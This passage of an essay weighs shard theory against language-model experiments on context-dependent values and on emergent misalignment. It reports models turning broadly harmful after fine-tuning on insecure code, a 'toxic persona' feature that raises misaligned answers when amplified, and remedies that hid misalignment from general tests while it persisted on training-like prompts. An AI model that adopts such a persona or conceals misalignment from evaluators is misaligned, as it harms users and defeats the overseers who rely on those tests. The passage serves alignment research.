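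A related experiment on countries tested whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect. For Llama 3.3 70B, the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's answers did so in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce.

Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap must be sampling error, because noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were the same in every context. For one pair in ten, the highest rate was more than about 22 times the lowest, but an exchange rate is a ratio of utilities, which becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero.

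It is unclear whether larger models depend more on context, because the answer depends on the measure. Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, the least sensitive. This is true of the share of significant changes in rank, which was 33% for Claude and 12% for Llama 8B. But small changes are easier to detect in a model that answers more consistently. The average change was 2.7 places for Llama 8B but only 1.5 for the much larger Llama 70B, and 2.6 for Claude.

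Comparing stated values with actual choices has the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared each ranking with the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the abstract questions about values and the dilemmas, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many correlations dropped to around zero or below. More capable models were more consistent only when they could avoid choosing in the abstract questions but not in the dilemmas.

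Changing the wording of a question is another way to change the context. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes a choice between treatments for a deadly disease. One version describes an option by how many people it saves, and another describes the same option by how many die. An agent that cared only about outcomes should make the same choice in both versions, because the outcomes are the same.

These results count against using one set of utilities for every situation, but they are only modest evidence for shards. All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested ranked countries of the Global South higher in vlogs than they did on average, although the models' developers are in three different countries. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from their pretraining text. If so, the imitation forecast might be correct.

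### When narrow training has broad effects

Shard theory predicts that the effects of training should appear mostly in situations like the training ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned (trained further) on code with security flaws began to behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, looks like the opposite of what shard theory predicts. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

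This training used imitation instead of reward, which a proponent might object to. However, imitating an example changes the network exactly as REINFORCE does when the reward is 1. The main difference is that a dataset, rather than the model, supplies the action. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, although it took substantially more steps.

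That study traced the effect to features inside the model, including one for a "toxic persona". These features became less active when the researchers retrained a misaligned model on correct data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by amplifying single features, and they could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

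*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence that fine-tuning on bad data activates a persona the model already had. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of directions in the network's activations, and those directions were present before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced it.

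Shard theory can accommodate this. If a computation that represents a malicious author helps produce flawed code, training on that code will strengthen it, and its influence will grow wherever the model uses it. But then the training setting doesn't determine where the effects will appear. To predict them, developers would also have to know what the network had learned earlier, which makes it less plausible that they can shape values through the reward schedule alone.

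The security course result fits the theory better, because the framing would have made no difference if only the trained behavior mattered. Turner's banana example makes a similar point about people. But the result fits a rival explanation equally well, in which the model treats the training text as evidence about what kind of author to imitate, in this case a harmless security teacher.

Other follow-ups disagree about how far the effect depends on context. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Ed Turner, not Alex Turner, and colleagues, 2025) argues that training produces broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. A later paper from the same group suggests that this happens because the broad solution is easier to learn. This is some evidence against the view that shards are narrow by default.

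Work by Dubiński and colleagues suggests the opposite. They tried three remedies: adding harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and instructing the model during training to behave badly, so that it doesn't learn to do so unasked. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the remedies hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the training, which is how a shard would behave.

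Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow task caused broad but uneven misalignment. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after fine-tuning from its activations on that question beforehand. They also varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. This is slight evidence against the claim that values depend heavily on the path of training, though the test covered only one short stage.

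### Prediction or explanation afterwards?

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment from shard theory before Betley and colleagues found it. Soligo and colleagues concede in their presentation that researchers don't understand language models well enough to know how fine-tuning will affect them. A skeptic of current training methods later commented that this was exactly the kind of result they would have predicted five years earlier, because they expected training to generalize in many crazy ways. But that expectation would also have fit most other surprising results. The only post that claims to confirm shard theory with a language model is an April Fools' joke on Turner's website, titled *shard theory confirmed*.

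In the next experiment of this kind, proponents of shard theory and of the persona account could make predictions before the model is fine-tuned. OpenAI's main misalignment score uses 44 test prompts. A proponent of shard theory could rank such prompts by how closely they resemble the training situations, and a proponent of the persona account by how strongly they activate the persona feature. The account whose ranking better matched the results would gain support.

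The training data should also include a habit that isn't associated with villains, such as always recommending the cheapest option. If that habit spreads as widely as harmful behavior does, the toxic persona can't fully explain the spread.

In one published experiment, broad misalignment increased when the same amount of bad data covered more subjects. That result would be a good basis for a forecast. Shard theory could have predicted it, because with more subjects covered, a new prompt is more likely to resemble something from training. The persona account also explains it, because an author who gives bad advice on many subjects is more likely to be malicious.

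### Are current models the wrong thing to test?

In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that tests on language models can't settle the dispute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the general abilities of a person. The classic worries about AI concern systems that plan as people do and form new values by reflecting on the ones they have. Ruthenis agreed that language models don't work this way, but he concluded from this that they weren't on the way to AGI, rather than that AGI would be safe. He wrote that anyone who imagines an AI as a "shard ecology" that reacts by instinct isn't imagining an AGI. He compared the mistake to studying gorillas' brains to win moral arguments with humans.

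In the replies, he conceded that his title may have been overstated, and said that shard theory applies to general intelligences but leaves out something essential about them. One reader objected that careful experiments on current models, such as training one to misbehave, can provide significant data. Another pointed out that useful AI could have turned out to need goals as strong as an animal's. The fact that it didn't is evidence about how much goal-directedness a given level of ability requires.

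Turner replied that language models exist, whereas the systems in the classic arguments may never exist. He also asked what shared mechanism would give both people and future AI stable goals across contexts. Shard theory at least proposes a shared mechanism, learning by prediction and reinforcement. Ruthenis answered that people are the only general intelligences anyone can study, and that both sides were extrapolating from about equally little evidence.

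He is right that a test on GPT-4 can't show what goals a far more capable system will have. But he needs a way to tell when a system has become relevant, or each new model could count as irrelevant until one causes a disaster. He comes close to giving one, because he doesn't think a system could automate all research without reasoning about how to reach its goals. The boundary is already harder to draw than it was in 2023, because GPT-5.6 Sol can often complete coding tasks that take a person a full working day, and "instinct" is a poor description of that ability.

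### Could reflection merge the shards?

Modern language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model could use it to notice that it treats similar cases differently, look for a principle that covers them all, and follow that principle from then on. People sometimes do this when they take up a moral philosophy. One LessWrong commenter thinks shard theory describes current models fairly well. But the commenter also thinks that more intelligence and reflection will by default make a system more coherent, until it effectively maximizes whichever of its competing goals won.

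This can happen only if the conclusion lasts beyond one conversation. A deployed network's weights usually stay fixed, so a principle that a model works out in one conversation affects later ones only if the system stores it in memory or developers train on it. Turner expects dangerous planning to come from the software that people build around models, not from hidden thoughts inside the network. If he's right, developers could often watch the merging happen in text.

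The model also has to act on the principle. Mahajan and colleagues tested something like this by giving each model its own stated ranking of values before the dilemmas. This seldom made the models' choices match the ranking better, and Claude models' choices consistently matched it less well. But the researchers supplied the ranking, and a model might respond differently to a principle it had reached through its own reasoning.

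Reasoning didn't remove the effect of context in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments either. Their models could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing, and the context also affected this reasoning. Models settled on an answer about halfway through their reasoning in news articles, but not until the final third in vlogs. This is a weak test because the prompt told each model to reason within the context. A better test would be to show a model its own conflicting choices from several contexts, ask it to write notes resolving the conflicts, and then test it in new contexts with and without those notes.

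Researchers would also need to tell one merged goal from several shards acting together. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat learns two routes to a big piece of cheese, one passing a small blue piece and the other a small pink piece. If it averages the routes, it may walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals and then plans, it collects all three. An assistant that had learned to protect privacy in medical work and to be thorough in research could face a similar problem in a medical study. A blend of habits might leave out half the details, whereas a merged goal should lead it to look for a method that serves both aims. A shard that plans could also find such a method, so success on a few tasks wouldn't show that the assistant had a merged goal.

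A trend over several generations of models would be more informative than any single result.

| Measurement | If values stay tied to context | If values merge |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for new contexts | The shard forecast keeps its lead over a single set of utilities. | The single set of utilities catches up. |
| Exchange rates | They differ between contexts by more than sampling error. | The differences shrink to sampling error. |
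| Longer reasoning | Choices in different contexts stay apart. | Choices move together, and stay together in later conversations. |
| Two trained values in conflict | The model often splits the difference. | The model usually finds a plan that serves both. |

Researchers would have to use the same procedure for every generation of models, since Mahajan and colleagues found a trend with capability under only one of their three procedures. Developers may also train models directly to answer consistently, which would look like merging even if reflection didn't cause the consistency. Researchers could check this by testing copies of the models saved before that training.
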